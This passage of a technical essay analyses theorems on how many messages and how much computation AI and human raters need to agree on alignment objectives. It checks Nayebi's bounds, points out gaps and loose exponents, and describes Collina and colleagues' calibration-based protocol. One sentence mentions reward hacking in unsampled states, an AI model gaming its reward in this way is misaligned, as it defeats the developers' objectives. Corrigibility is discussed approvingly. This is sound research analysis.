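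We can construct a common prior by giving s₁ a weight of 9 and working along the graph. A pharmacist who knows that the dose is correct thinks an adult is nine times as likely as a child, so s₂ gets a weight of 1. A clinic that knows the patient is a child thinks both doses are equally likely, so s₄ also gets 1. The pharmacist's beliefs about a wrong dose then give s₃ a weight of 9. The last step around the cycle tests whether these weights are consistent. The clinic's beliefs about adults require s₃ and s₁ to have equal weights, and they do. Dividing by the total of 20 gives the prior (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05).

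Now suppose the clinic believes that chatbots get the dose wrong for four children in five, but still thinks both doses are equally likely for adults. State s₄ then gets a weight of 4 and s₃ gets 36. But the clinic's beliefs about adults require s₃ to have the same weight as s₁, which is 9, so no common prior fits.

If the graph has no cycle, such a contradiction cannot arise, because there is only one route from any state to any other. Any beliefs the raters hold then fit some common prior. When the graph is in one piece, Hellman and Samet call partitions with this property *tight*. With N raters and D states, the partitions then have at most (N − 1)D + 1 groups in total, and they are tight exactly when they reach that number. The two raters in the painkiller case have four groups and would need five.

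Hellman and Samet prove that, without tightness, the beliefs that fit a common prior form a *nowhere dense* set, which means that an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can destroy the fit. In the painkiller case, four numbers describe the raters' beliefs, one for each group, but three are enough to describe a prior over four states. To fit a common prior, the beliefs must therefore satisfy one extra equation, which is the test at the end of the cycle.

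A message can remove a cycle by splitting a group. When the pharmacist announces its estimate, 0.94 for a correct dose or 0.18 for a wrong one, the clinic learns whether the dose is correct. The clinic's two groups become four, and the graph splits into two pieces without cycles, one for the correct dose and one for the wrong dose. Even the clinic with the pessimistic view of doses for children now has beliefs that fit a common prior. Here the first stage works as Nayebi intends and takes one message.

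With more than two raters, the condition becomes very demanding. If two raters both confuse the same pair of states, their beliefs fit only if they give those states the same relative probabilities, and nothing guarantees that they will. Any beliefs are therefore sure to fit only if, for every pair of states, all raters except at most one can tell the two apart. With four raters, that means at least three for each pair. By the time raters whose data were initially private meet this condition, they will have revealed most of what they know about the state, even though they sent only estimates.

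### How many messages the theorem allows

Each split adds one group, and N raters can have at most ND groups in total, so the first stage needs at most about ND splits. Nayebi argues that raters who have not yet agreed will produce at least one split in every N or so messages, which gives a limit of order N²D messages for each objective.

For the second stage, Nayebi uses Aaronson's result for a network and assumes the worst shape, a ring, whose diameter is close to N. The whole protocol then needs

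O( MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) )

messages for M objectives, where D is the largest number of states for any objective, ε is the smallest tolerance, and δ is the permitted probability of failure for all pairs of raters and all objectives together. Nayebi repeats this bound in the 2026 paper. The limit has the same order if the raters send Aaronson's "high", "medium" and "low" instead of exact estimates, with the observer counted as one more rater.

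The second term is larger than it needs to be. Nayebi cites Aaronson's Theorem 10 for a limit of order Nd²/(δε)², but the theorem in Aaronson's paper gives Nd²/(δε²), with δ to the first power. The proof supports that version, since each round of progress raises an average square by an amount proportional to δε². Dividing by δ² instead of δ makes the limit higher, so Nayebi's version is still valid for raters with a common prior.

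The extra δ also affects the other exponents. For all pairs to agree on all M objectives, each pair may fail on each objective with probability at most δ/(MN²). Squaring this bound introduces a factor of M²N⁴ instead of MN². With Aaronson's exponent, the second term becomes M²N⁵/(ε²δ), which is smaller by a factor of MN²/δ.

With four raters, five objectives, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring the unknown constant in the O notation, Nayebi's second term is about 20 billion messages, and the corrected one is 12.8 million. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about a million and the first term is 84 million messages. After the correction, the first stage therefore appears to need more messages than the second, rather than fewer. The first stage dominates only above 256 million states in the published bound, but above 160,000 with Aaronson's exponent.

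Ten more facts raise the first term to 86 billion. In slides for a June 2026 talk, Nayebi stresses this linear dependence on D and notes that D is usually exponentially large in practice. This scaling is inefficient for what the first stage does. Twenty yes-or-no facts fit into 20 bits, so raters who collectively knew them all and were free to share them could settle the matter with a few short messages.

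### A test with two states

The limit on the first stage assumes that raters who disagree will keep learning from each other, which can fail when their priors differ. Suppose a response is harmless if the user was joking and harmful if not, and neither rater has any data about which is true. Each rater's partition then puts both states in one group. Rater A's prior probability that the user was joking is 0.2 and rater B's is 0.8, so they estimate the probability that the response is harmless at 0.2 and 0.8.

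A announces 0.2. A would have announced this in both states, so B cannot rule out either one and stays at 0.8. A learns nothing from B's announcement for the same reason. The raters remain 0.6 apart however long they continue, although the theorem bounds the number of messages needed to come within 0.2. A different kind of message would not help, because a rater's message can depend only on what the rater knows, and each rater knows the same thing in both states.

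Two edges join the same two nodes in the graph, forming a cycle. A common prior would have to give the second state four times the weight of the first to match A's beliefs, but a quarter of the weight to match B's. Step 2 of the algorithm therefore finds no common prior, step 1 changes nothing, and the loop never ends. The two raters would bet against each other indefinitely, because at even odds on whether the user was joking, each expects to win 0.6 of the stake.

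No assumption in the 2025 proof or the 2026 theorem excludes this case. The raters are rational, there are finitely many states, each rater knows the other's partition, and both send messages. Priors of (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3), which are 0.8 apart, lead to the same deadlock, so it doesn't arise only because the prior distance here, 1.2, is outside the range of 0 to 1 stated in the 2025 paper.

Disagreement between priors is the normal case here rather than a rare exception, even though the lemma behind the first stage guarantees a common prior "with probability 1" over the raters' possible beliefs. If two raters drew their priors at random from a continuous range, the priors would coincide with probability zero.

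The 2026 paper assumes connected and tight partitions in one of its lower bounds, and tightness would exclude the two-state case. The theorem about reaching agreement does not include that assumption. Adding it would make the first stage pointless, because any beliefs would fit a common prior before the first message. The paper leaves the proof of the lemma to an extended version, but any condition stated there would still have to appear in the theorem.

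The gap in the 2025 proof is in the step from disagreement to learning. Nayebi argues that if two raters still disagree, one of them must find the other's message highly improbable, and this surprise splits a group. Aumann's theorem implies that disagreement leads to a split if the raters have a common prior, but the proof uses this step before they have one. A may well be surprised to hear 0.8, but the surprise is about B's opinion and rules out neither state. Hellman and Samet's result cannot fill the gap, because it covers only which partitions guarantee a common prior, not whether messages will produce them.

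### Raters who know the answer between them

One possible fix is to assume that the raters' combined data always identify the state. This rules out the joking user, but it is not enough if the raters send only estimates. Suppose a chatbot has recommended either an adult's or a child's dose, and the objective is 1 if the dose suits the patient and 0 otherwise. The pharmacist knows which dose it was, and the clinic knows the patient's age. The pharmacist believes chatbots match the dose to the patient 80% of the time, and the clinic believes they do so 20% of the time.

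| Dose | Patient | Objective | Pharmacist's prior | Clinic's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult's | adult | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| adult's | child | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| child's | adult | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| child's | child | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The pharmacist announces 0.8 whichever dose it sees, and the clinic announces 0.2 whatever the patient's age. Neither announcement carries any information about the state, so the raters repeat them forever, although together they know whether the dose is right. Either rater could tell the other the answer with one word, "adult" or "child".

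A theorem that also required messages to reveal each sender's group would be correct, because every rater would learn the state and their priors would no longer matter. But the raters would in effect have pooled their private data, which the protocol was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another repair is to merge states that nobody can tell apart. The joking user and the serious user would become one case, "a user who may be joking", and the objective would need one value for it. A would set that value at 0.2 and B at 0.8. This would move the disagreement from the priors into the objective, which the theorem assumes A and B share.

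A deeper objection is that rational raters should not have different priors. Aaronson, drawing on Cowen and Hanson, asks what could have caused the difference. If it was a career or a teacher, the two people had the same prior before that influence, and their seemingly different priors are beliefs formed from different experiences. Tracing the causes back further leads to genes, and Aaronson asks why anyone should trust an opinion that different genes would have reversed.

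If this is right, the two-state description is incomplete. A full state would include why A distrusts users who claim to be joking and why B does not, and B's 0.8 would then be evidence about B's past experience. The argument is somewhat convincing for a rater whose opinion comes from experience that it could describe. It is less useful for a protocol, because the raters would need a common prior over life histories. The number of states, which is already the main factor in how much work the protocol takes, would also grow enormously.

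Nayebi hopes, more practically, that models trained largely on human text may have priors close to those of people, at least on average. Before the raters see any private data, their estimates can differ by at most ν/2, so a small prior distance keeps them close. But their estimates can still differ widely in rare cases. Suppose two raters agree that one prompt in 100 comes from a user in crisis and agree about all other prompts. For the crisis prompts, one thinks a certain reply is safe with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. Their prior distance is only 0.016, but once both know that the user is in crisis, their estimates differ by 0.8. With δ = 0.05, they would still meet the criterion of agreement while disagreeing about every user in crisis.

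*Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022) gives a criterion that a developer could use to detect a missing common prior without seeing the private data. It needs only the record of two people telling each other their probabilities for an event and updating them. In the examples above, endless repetition of two different numbers proves that the raters lack a common prior, because ideal raters with a common prior and finitely many states must eventually agree. A few repetitions prove little, since raters with a common prior can also repeat conflicting estimates before they agree.

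### Adopting a prior that nobody held

When step 2 finds a common prior, the raters may end up with one that none of them started from. The constructed prior still reproduces each rater's present beliefs, so no estimate changes when the raters adopt it. Later messages also have the same effect as they would under the original priors, since a rater updates only on states it still considers possible. The constructed prior is useful mainly because it lets Aaronson's proof apply.

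Using the constructed prior changes the meaning of the guarantee, because Aaronson's 1 − δ is a probability under the common prior, which is now the constructed one. In the painkiller case with equally likely doses, s₄ (a wrong dose for a child) has probability 0.05 under the constructed prior but 0.25 under the clinic's original prior. With δ = 0.1, a protocol that failed only in s₄ would satisfy the guarantee, although under the clinic's original prior it would fail for one patient in four.

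Hellman and Samet prove that at most one common prior fits the raters' beliefs if the graph is connected and every rater gives some probability to each state it considers possible. Once messages have split the graph into pieces, the beliefs no longer determine how much probability each piece receives. A prior that gives all its probability to one piece can still fit. The algorithm would therefore also have to require that the prior give some probability to the piece containing the true state. The raters can check this because they have common knowledge of which piece they are in.

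In the two-state case, the raters could still adopt a compromise such as (0.5, 0.5). They would agree at once, but A's estimate of harmlessness would have risen from 0.2 to 0.5 without any evidence about the user. Prior distance doesn't single out this compromise either, because every prior from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2) requires the same total change of 1.2. Picking one means choosing an aggregation rule that sets how much each rater's opinion counts.

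## How much communication and computation agreement costs

Aaronson's and Nayebi's limits on the number of messages are upper bounds, meant to guarantee that a particular protocol finishes within that number. A *lower bound* is the least communication or computation that any protocol in a given class needs, at least for some objectives and priors. Nayebi states several and concludes from them that people and AI systems can agree only on a short list of objectives. In *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, an informal account of the same work, he says he wanted lower bounds because nobody really knows how hard alignment is.

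Lower bounds count bits instead of messages, since one exact estimate can carry any amount of data.

### Two raters and one objective

Suppose harmlessness is the average of two scores between 0 and 1, x for how accurate a stated dose is and y for how well the drug suits the patient. The pharmacist knows only x, and the clinic knows only y. Both raters consider x and y independent and uniformly distributed. They want their estimates of harmlessness to be within ε = 0.01 of each other in every case.

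Two raters can estimate harmlessness, the average of their scores, to within 0.01 of each other by exchanging twelve bits. Each rater divides the range from 0 to 1 into 50 equal intervals and sends the number of the interval that contains its score, which takes six bits. The other rater takes the score to be the interval's midpoint, which is off by at most 0.01. Since that score makes up half of the average, each rater's estimate is off by at most 0.005, so the two estimates differ by at most 0.01.

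A counting argument shows that no protocol can do it with fewer than ten bits. A conversation of t bits can go in at most 2ᵗ different ways. Take one of these ways and consider all the scores that would have produced it. Each message depends only on the sender's own score and the earlier messages, so any x that fits the conversation fits it together with any y that does. The clinic's final estimate depends on y and on the conversation, but not on which of the fitting values x really has. If two fitting values of x were more than 4ε apart, the pharmacist's estimates for them would differ by more than 2ε, and the clinic's estimate could not be within ε of both. The fitting values of x therefore span at most 4ε, and the same goes for y. One conversation covers at most 16ε² of the possible pairs of scores, so there must be at least 1/(16ε²) conversations, and

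t ≥ 2 log₂(1/(4ε)).

With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, agreement requires at least 625 possible conversations, and therefore at least ten bits. Halving the tolerance adds two bits. Allowing a small failure rate changes the constants, but the number of bits still grows as log(1/ε).

The ten bits from the counting argument are far fewer than the 200,000 messages allowed by Aaronson's upper bound of 1/(δε²) for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The upper bound covers every objective, while the counting argument concerns one simple objective that the raters can settle by sending their scores. Harder objectives may need far more than ten bits, but the counting argument does not show that they do.

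### Bounds for many objectives and many raters

If M objectives depend on separate private scores, two raters have to run the agreement process M times. Nayebi also adds a factor of N² for N raters. His three bounds on communication have the same form but cover different classes of protocol. In these bounds, ν is the prior distance and D is the number of states.

| Bits needed, up to a constant factor | Protocols covered |
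|---|---|
| MN² log(1/ε) | every protocol |
| MN² [ν + log(1/ε)] | "smooth" protocols |
| MN² [Dν + log(1/ε)] | protocols that first establish a common prior, using messages that shift beliefs only by bounded factors |

A protocol is *smooth* if, when the raters agree, their beliefs about the state are closer together, by a stated margin, than their priors were. A protocol can produce agreement without being smooth. For example, two raters can both end up putting a response's harmlessness at 0.4, one because it doubts the dose and the other because it thinks the patient is a child.

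Nayebi calls the bound for smooth protocols a strict improvement on the general one, but the improvement is small because he takes ν to be at most 1. With ε = 0.01, log₂(1/ε) is 6.6, so adding ν raises the sum in brackets to at most 7.6. For any tolerance of one half or less, the two bounds grow in the same way.

The last row of the table could make a much larger difference, because D can be enormous. Under the condition on messages, a message of b bits can be at most βᵇ times as probable in one state as in any other. With β = 3, a single bit can change the odds between two states by at most a factor of three. A rater who answers a yes-or-no question truthfully three times out of four, and falsely otherwise, meets this condition. The pharmacist's announcements in the painkiller case do not, because each rules out two of the four states. Nayebi considers gradual shifts of belief more realistic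 for people and models, and shows how to adapt messages of "high", "medium" and "low" to β = 3 with little overhead.

With a million states and a prior distance of 0.8, the term Dν comes to 800,000 bits for each pair of raters. These bits seem unnecessary. Nayebi assumes here that the raters' partitions are connected and tight, and Hellman and Samet proved that any beliefs on such partitions fit a common prior. The raters could adopt that prior before the first message and then use Aaronson's protocol, whose length does not depend on D. The bound and Aaronson's result therefore conflict when D is large, unless making the messages gradual takes more communication as D grows.

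### Whether the cost grows with the square of the number of raters

All three bounds contain the factor N². In the 2025 version of the paper, which includes the proofs, Nayebi uses an objective that is a sum of private numbers, one for each rater. Any two raters on their own would need on the order of log(1/ε) bits. He adds up these bits over all pairs, about N²/2 in total.

The addition is not valid, because one message can serve many pairs. The raters can line up and pass along a running total. The first sends its number to the second, which adds its own and passes the sum on, until the last rater has the total and sends it back along the line. This takes 2(N − 1) messages.

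To keep messages short, each rater rounds the running total to the nearest multiple of ε/N. The N roundings together cause an error of at most ε/2, so every rater knows that the true total is within ε/2 of the final rounded total. Each rater's estimate is therefore also within ε/2 of the rounded total, and any two estimates are within ε of each other. This holds for any private numbers and any priors. In Nayebi's construction, each rater contributes at most one half, so the total lies between 0 and N/2. There are about N²/(2ε) possible rounded values, and a message takes about log₂(N²/(2ε)) bits.

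For 1,000 raters and ε = 0.01, the running total takes 1,998 messages of 25.6 bits each, or about 51,000 bits in all. The published bound of N² log₂(1/ε), which leaves out a constant factor, comes to 6.6 million, about 130 times as much. At 10,000 raters, the ratio is about 1,000. Because the ratio keeps growing with the number of raters, no constant factor can close the gap.

Nayebi's framework also requires objectives between 0 and 1, but a sum of numbers up to one half can exceed 1 when there are more than two raters. Dividing the sum by N/2, where N is the number of raters, brings it back into range, but then each rater's number has little effect. If the raters share a prior under which the numbers are independent, their estimates differ by at most 1/N before anyone sends a message. With 1,000 raters that is 0.001, so they already agree to within 0.01 and need no communication.

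In the 2026 conference text, raters broadcast their messages to everyone, so the exchange needs even fewer bits. If all values are equally likely, each rater can announce its number to within an interval of width ε using about 5.6 bits, so 1,000 raters need about 5,600 bits. The total comes close to the published figure only if each broadcast is counted once for each of its 999 listeners. That would be a strange way to count for a bound meant to cover every protocol, including Nayebi's own, in which raters send messages to one neighbour at a time.

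So the proof of the N² factor fails. Another objective might restore the factor, but this seems impossible for raters with a common prior and fixed tolerances, because when all messages go through one central rater, Aaronson's upper bound on the communication needed for each pair to agree grows only in proportion to N, whatever the objective. For raters with different priors, Nayebi's statement is trivially true. It claims only that some case needs at least that many bits, and the two raters who disagree about whether a user was joking will not agree after any number of bits.

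A weaker lower bound, one factor of N below what Nayebi claims, does hold for raters who send separate messages. Suppose one rater knows the value of the objective and the others know nothing about it. Each of the other N − 1 raters must receive the value to within ε, which takes at least log₂(1/(2ε)) bits. With M unrelated objectives, the raters therefore need on the order of MN log(1/ε) bits.

The number of messages needed for agreement can grow with the square of the number of participants when some of them may lie. Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may fail in any way, including by sending false messages. An appendix to *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (2026) gives a lower bound on the order of n + f² messages for any protocol in which every processor receives a message, where n is the number of processors and up to f of them may be Byzantine.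 A processor that relies on only a few others might receive nothing if all of them fail. Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer give a protocol that brings the honest participants' values within ε of each other using on the order of n² log(L/ε) messages, where L is the size of the largest honest input.

With L = 1, their formula has the same shape as Nayebi's bound for a single objective, but it includes the work of protecting against dishonest raters. The running total has no such protection, so one dishonest rater can change it to any value. Nayebi assumes honest raters, so the need for protection cannot explain his bound. A developer who did not trust all the raters might still need a protocol that scales as roughly N².

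### Raters who can only estimate by sampling

So far we have assumed that raters can calculate any expectation instantly. Nayebi also considers raters with limited computation, who can only evaluate the objective in a given state and draw random states from another rater's prior. Each operation takes time, and Nayebi allows more time for people than for AI systems.

Interpreting a message takes a lot of computation because the recipient has to simulate how the sender arrived at it. In the painkiller case, the pharmacist knows that the dose is correct and can estimate harmlessness by drawing, say, 100 states with a correct dose and averaging their values. When the clinic announces 0.2, the pharmacist has to work out what the clinic would have announced in each of those 100 states. Each answer requires another 100 draws from the states that the clinic could not have told apart from that one,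 which makes 10,000 draws in total. When the pharmacist replies, the clinic has to simulate the pharmacist simulating the clinic, which takes a million draws. These nested samples form a *sampling tree*, whose number of branches multiplies by 100 with every message.

At 30 seconds per state, a person would need 83 hours for 10,000 evaluations, so human raters could barely get past the first message. The assumption that raters can sample from each other's priors is also demanding. Nayebi describes this ability as a limited theory of mind and assumes it in place of raters knowing each other's partitions.

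Estimates from samples contain small random errors, which can mislead a listener interpreting an exact message. Suppose the clinic announces 0.2, but the pharmacist's simulation of the clinic gives 0.203 for the true state. If the pharmacist requires an exact match, she will rule out the true state. Nayebi therefore has each rater add random noise to its estimate before sending it. The listener can then calculate how probable the message is in each simulated state, and a small simulation error changes that probability only slightly.

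Nayebi uses triangular noise, which makes small errors the most likely and larger ones steadily less likely until they are impossible. His proof does not work with noise that is equally likely anywhere within a fixed range, because the probability of such noise falls abruptly to zero at the edges. A tiny sampling error near an edge could then turn a possible state into an impossible one. With ε = 0.2, the triangular noise changes a message by at most about 0.005, so it has little effect on the estimates.

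Nayebi bounds the total time by multiplying the time for a round of sampling and evaluation by the size of the tree. Once the raters have a common prior, the size is at most about

k^(9M²N⁷/(δε)²),

where k is the number of samples at each branching. Finding a common prior first adds another term, whose exponent grows with N²D. The exponents come from the number of messages, since each message adds a level to the tree.

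Nayebi illustrates the bound with a very easy case, in which two raters share a common prior and one objective and need only agree to within ε = 1/2, with a failure rate of δ = 1/2. With 100 samples at each branching, the formula gives about 10^36,864. Nayebi also requires that an observer who saw the state and all the messages should hardly be able to tell these raters from ideal ones, which takes far more samples per branching. When he sets the observer's permitted advantage at 1/2, the number of operations is a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros. By the estimate he cites, the number of atoms in the universe has 80 digits.

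This number reflects how loose the bound is more than how hard the task is. By Aaronson's bound, ideal raters with the same tolerances need at most eight messages. A tree with eight levels and 100 samples at each branching has 10¹⁶ leaves, which is a lot of computation but well within the range that occurs in practice. Noisy messages would add levels, so 10¹⁶ is not a guaranteed upper limit. But most of the difference between the two numbers comes from the N⁷, which allows for many raters arranged in a ring, and from the extra factor of δ that Nayebi attributes to Aaronson, neither of which has much to do with two raters talking to each other. The bound also covers only one method of simulating ideal raters, so it leaves open whether another method could bring limited raters to agreement with less computation.

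The sampling tree does show convincingly that the number of messages is a poor measure of effort. If the raters interpret each message as the theory requires, it takes them many times as much computation as the one before it.

### Finding a rare disagreement

Nayebi also gives a lower bound for sampling, which is easier to believe. If two raters' priors are a distance ν apart, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples to discover the difference. This is because one can pair draws from the two priors so that each pair differs with probability only ν/2. After n pairs, the chance that any pair has differed is at most nν/2, so an even chance of noticing a difference takes at least 1/ν draws.

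The two raters in the previous section who disagree only about users in crisis (one prompt in 100) have a prior distance of 0.016, so they need at least 63 draws for an even chance of discovering that they disagree. If only one prompt in a million came from a user in crisis, they would need at least 625,000. Sampling trees multiply this effort, since every branching can miss rare states in the same way.

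Nayebi then makes the rare state's probability shrink on the order of e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, so the resources required grow exponentially in D. The result is valid, but the case is strange. With only 100 states, the rare state would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and no chatbot will ever encounter it. The raters don't need to find it to agree, because the agreement criterion permits failure with probability δ and they can ignore any difference confined to states much rarer than that. They have to look for it only if the protocol requires them to reach a common prior first.

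The bound matters more for states that are rare but do occur, like the user in crisis. The raters can meet the criterion while still disagreeing about such users, so a developer who cares about them has to search for the disagreement deliberately. Nayebi recommends choosing the parts of the state space where mistakes would do the most harm and giving each its own tolerance and failure rate. If the two raters looked only at users in crisis, their prior distance would be 1.6 instead of 0.016, and they would need only a handful of cases to find the difference. A rater who suspected a problem could also ask what the other thought about users in crisis, which a protocol based on random samples does not allow. Nayebi also draws a conclusion from this bound about reward hacking, which depends on how a reward model behaves in states that nobody sampled.

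### Whether the list of objectives has to be short

Nayebi presents the lower bounds as a "No-Free-Lunch" principle. He argues that encoding all human values is intractable because every objective adds to the communication and computation needed for agreement, so developers should choose a small set of values that people can agree on. He suggests compressing objectives, delegating some of them, or revealing them gradually instead of specifying everything at once. His candidate, set out in separate work, is a small set of values for *corrigibility*, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown by its operators.

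The resources these bounds require grow in proportion to M, the number of objectives, so 20 objectives require twice as much as ten. This does not establish that the list of objectives has to be short. Nayebi obtains exponential requirements by letting the number of objectives be exponential, for example by having about as many objectives as states, which would make the list too long to write down. M appears in the exponent of his bound for limited raters, but that is an upper bound, so it does not prove that exponential resources are necessary.

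The N² factor also strongly affects how many objectives are practical. A single comparison between two responses gives at most one bit. If 1,000 raters had to exchange 6.6 million bits for each objective, every rater would need to supply about 6,600 comparisons per objective, or 660,000 for a hundred objectives, which would be a strong reason to keep the list of objectives short. With the running total, each rater sends about 51 bits per objective, or 5,100 for a hundred, which is a lot of work but possible. Real objectives also overlap, and raters do not have to exchange the same facts twice. For example, the facts that determine whether a medical answer is harmless often also determine whether the model should have refused to give it.

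Raters can sometimes avoid agreeing on separate objectives. Nayebi points out that an objective can be whether a given action is the best one available. A developer who only needs to choose between two replies could then ask raters to agree on which reply is better, instead of on helpfulness, harmlessness and privacy separately. This shortens the list of objectives by putting the rule for weighing the three inside a single objective, but the raters would still have to agree on that rule.

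Another objection is that pretraining already supplies many of the necessary bits. A language model has been trained on a vast amount of human writing before any rater sends it a message, and that writing contains a great deal about what people want. Even the disputed bound, for five objectives and 1,000 raters, is 33 million bits, or about four megabytes, which is a tiny fraction of the text used to train such a model. Lower bounds on communication include only what the raters still have to tell each other, so what the model has already learned does not count toward them.

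Pretraining might bring the model's prior close to people's, as Nayebi hopes, but his log(1/ε) term remains even when the prior distance is zero. The term comes from private numbers that the other raters cannot predict, such as the judgements a hospital's clinicians made last week, which are not in any public text. The sampling bound also means that smaller remaining differences take longer to find. This argument works for preference data that are truly private and unpredictable, but it is much less persuasive for human values in general. A model trained on enough text can predict most people's views on most questions, so raters would need to exchange messages only about the cases it gets wrong.

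## Replacing priors with calibrated predictions

Aaronson's raters need a common prior, Nayebi's have to construct one, and both have to work out what every message implies about the state. *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Collina and colleagues, drops these requirements. Its raters judge many cases in a row and learn the outcome after each one, so a track record can take the place of a prior. Raters whose track records meet a condition called *conversation calibration* agree on nearly all cases about as quickly as Aaronson's ideal reasoners.

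On each of T cases, raters A and B see their own private data. A announces a prediction of the outcome y, a number between 0 and 1. B replies with its own prediction, and they take turns until two successive predictions differ by less than ε. Both then learn y, and the next case begins. With preference data, y could be 1 if a user later picks the first of two responses and 0 if the user picks the second. The theory's guarantees require no assumption about where the cases come from and hold even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

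### Checking conversation calibration

A rater is calibrated in the ordinary sense if the outcomes average 0.7 over the cases where it predicts 0.7, and likewise for every other value. Conversation calibration applies the same test separately for each message the rater might be answering. Take the cases that reach round k, where each message counts as a round, and in which A's last prediction was v′ and B's reply was v. B is conversation-calibrated if the outcomes in each such group average v, which means that

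Σ (v − y) = 0

over the cases in the group. The condition for A's replies to B is the same.

Suppose A and B have judged 40 cases, with these results for the first two messages.

| A's prediction | B's reply | Cases | Cases with outcome 1 | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Both raters are calibrated in the ordinary sense. For example, B replied 0.5 in 20 cases, and the outcome was 1 in 10 of them. But B is not conversation-calibrated, because it ignored information in A's prediction. When A predicted 0.8 and B replied 0.5, the outcomes averaged 0.7, and when A predicted 0.2 and B replied 0.5, they averaged 0.3.

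This made B's predictions worse than A's. The average squared error, the average of (prediction − y)², is 0.16 for A and 0.17 for B. If B had replied 0.7 and 0.3 in the first two rows, it would have been conversation-calibrated and its error would have been 0.15. With ε = 0.2, the raters would also have agreed in all 40 cases after two messages.

### Why long conversations are rare

Consider the cases in which A said a and B replied b. If B is conversation-calibrated, the outcomes average b, and the squared error of any other fixed prediction is larger by the square of its distance from b:

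avg((a − y)²) = avg((b − y)²) + (a − b)².

B's reply therefore lowers the average squared error by the squared gap between the two predictions. In the corrected table, every gap is 0.1, so the error falls by 0.01, from 0.16 to 0.15.

A conversation continues only if the gap is at least ε, so in those cases the error falls by at least ε². Finished cases keep their last prediction. If more than a fraction δ of the T cases continue after a given message, the average error over all T falls by more than ε²δ. The average error lies between 0 and 1, so this can happen after at most 1/(ε²δ) messages, the same limit as Aaronson's. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 500 messages.

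Real raters are only approximately calibrated. They also have to sort each other's messages into ranges, or *buckets*, because an exact value such as 0.7134 may never recur. The full theorem allows for both, and states that in all but a share δ of the cases the raters agree after at most

K ≤ 1 / (ε²δ − β(T))

messages. The allowance β(T) depends on the width of the buckets and the calibration error, and shrinks as the number of cases grows. Once it is no more than half of ε²δ, the limit is 2/(ε²δ), or 1,000 messages in the example. Apart from similar allowances, the raters' predictions are then also at least as accurate on average as either rater's first ones.

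In this theorem, δ is the share of actual cases in which the raters fail, so it doesn't depend on anyone's prior. The revealed outcomes also break the deadlock between the two raters who put the probability that a user was joking at 0.2 and 0.8. If 40% of such users turn out to be joking, neither rater is calibrated, and both have to move to 0.4. They need to see many such users first, whereas a common prior would let them agree on a single case. Ideal raters with a correct prior automatically become conversation-calibrated over a long sequence, so Aaronson's setting is a special case.

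### More than two raters

With n raters, one serves as a hub. The hub must be conversation-calibrated towards each of the other raters separately, while they only have to be calibrated towards the hub. Calibrating the hub to every combination of their messages would be impractical, because nine other raters and ten buckets give a billion combinations. Calibrating it to each rater separately involves only 90 pairs of a rater and a bucket. A conversation ends when every rater is within ε/2 of the hub, and therefore within ε of every other rater.

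Collina and colleagues give the limit as 2n/(ε²δ) messages in their introduction. Their formal theorem gives n/(ε²δ/4 − η(T)), where η(T) is another allowance that shrinks with T, so the limit is close to 4n/(ε²δ). On any one case, only one rater might disagree with the hub, so the proof can guarantee an improvement of only about ε²δ/(4n) per full cycle of n messages. But the proof counts this improvement once per message. Counting it once per cycle raises the limit to about 4n²/(ε²δ). For four raters with the tolerances above, that is 32,000 messages instead of 8,000.

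### Raters who name only an action

People often find it easier to name a choice than a number, so in another version of the protocol each rater privately predicts d quantities, such as a response's scores on d objectives, but announces only the action it considers best. A known utility function, which must be linear in the outcome, assigns each action a value between 0 and 1 for each outcome. The raters agree when each thinks the other's action has utility within ε of the best. Calibration now requires the speaker's average prediction to match the average outcome among cases with the same last two announced actions.

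The proof uses utility in place of squared error. When a speaker rejects the last action because it expects its own to be better by more than ε, it is right on average, so average utility in those cases rises by more than ε. Since utility cannot exceed 1, agreement takes at most 1/(εδ) + 1 messages for long sequences, or 101 with the usual tolerances, regardless of the number of objectives. Raters who announce all d predictions need up to 2d/(ε²δ) messages, or 5,000 for five objectives.

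The proof has a gap because it assumes that utility rises by ε whenever the raters still disagree. Suppose A thinks the first response is better by 0.5, and B replies that the second is better by 0.01. A objects to B's choice, so they still disagree, but B's reply has raised utility by only 0.01. The limit does hold if the conversation ends as soon as the rater whose turn it is finds the other's last action within ε of the best, as B would find A's choice here.

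### Converting an existing predictor

Collina and colleagues show how to turn any predictor, such as a fitted reward model, into a rater that is conversation-calibrated however the other rater behaves. The converted rater's first message is the predictor's own output. For later messages, it runs a separate calibration routine for each combination of round and bucket of the other rater's last message. For example, one routine handles round 3 when the other rater has just announced a value between 0.6 and 0.7.

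They use a simple routine by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. It chooses from a grid of possible predictions and keeps a running total, for each one, of how far it has been above or below the outcomes. It finds two neighbouring values where the lower has not been too high on balance and the upper has not been too low, and predicts either one. Once the outcome is known, it adds the case to the total for whichever of the two was closer to the outcome. Over T cases, its predictions differ from some perfectly calibrated sequence by at most 2√T + 1 in total. For 10,000 cases, this bound is 201, or about 0.02 per case.

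This takes little computation but many cases, because each routine learns only from its own round and bucket. The theory requires T to be on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³). With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that is 125 million cases before any constant factor, and about 1.7 trillion with the constants in the proof. Even with both tolerances at one half, the total with constants is 7 million, while MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses. The requirement allows for an adversary who chooses the outcomes, so ordinary data may need far fewer cases, but the paper reports no experiments showing how many.

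Naming only actions, rather than giving numerical predictions, reduces the number of cases needed to the order of L²d³m⁵/(ε²δ²), where m is the number of actions and L measures how strongly utility depends on the outcome. For a choice between two responses, m and d are both 2 and L can be 1, so about 2.6 million cases are needed, ignoring constant factors, compared with 125 million for numerical predictions.

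### What could serve as the outcome for preference data

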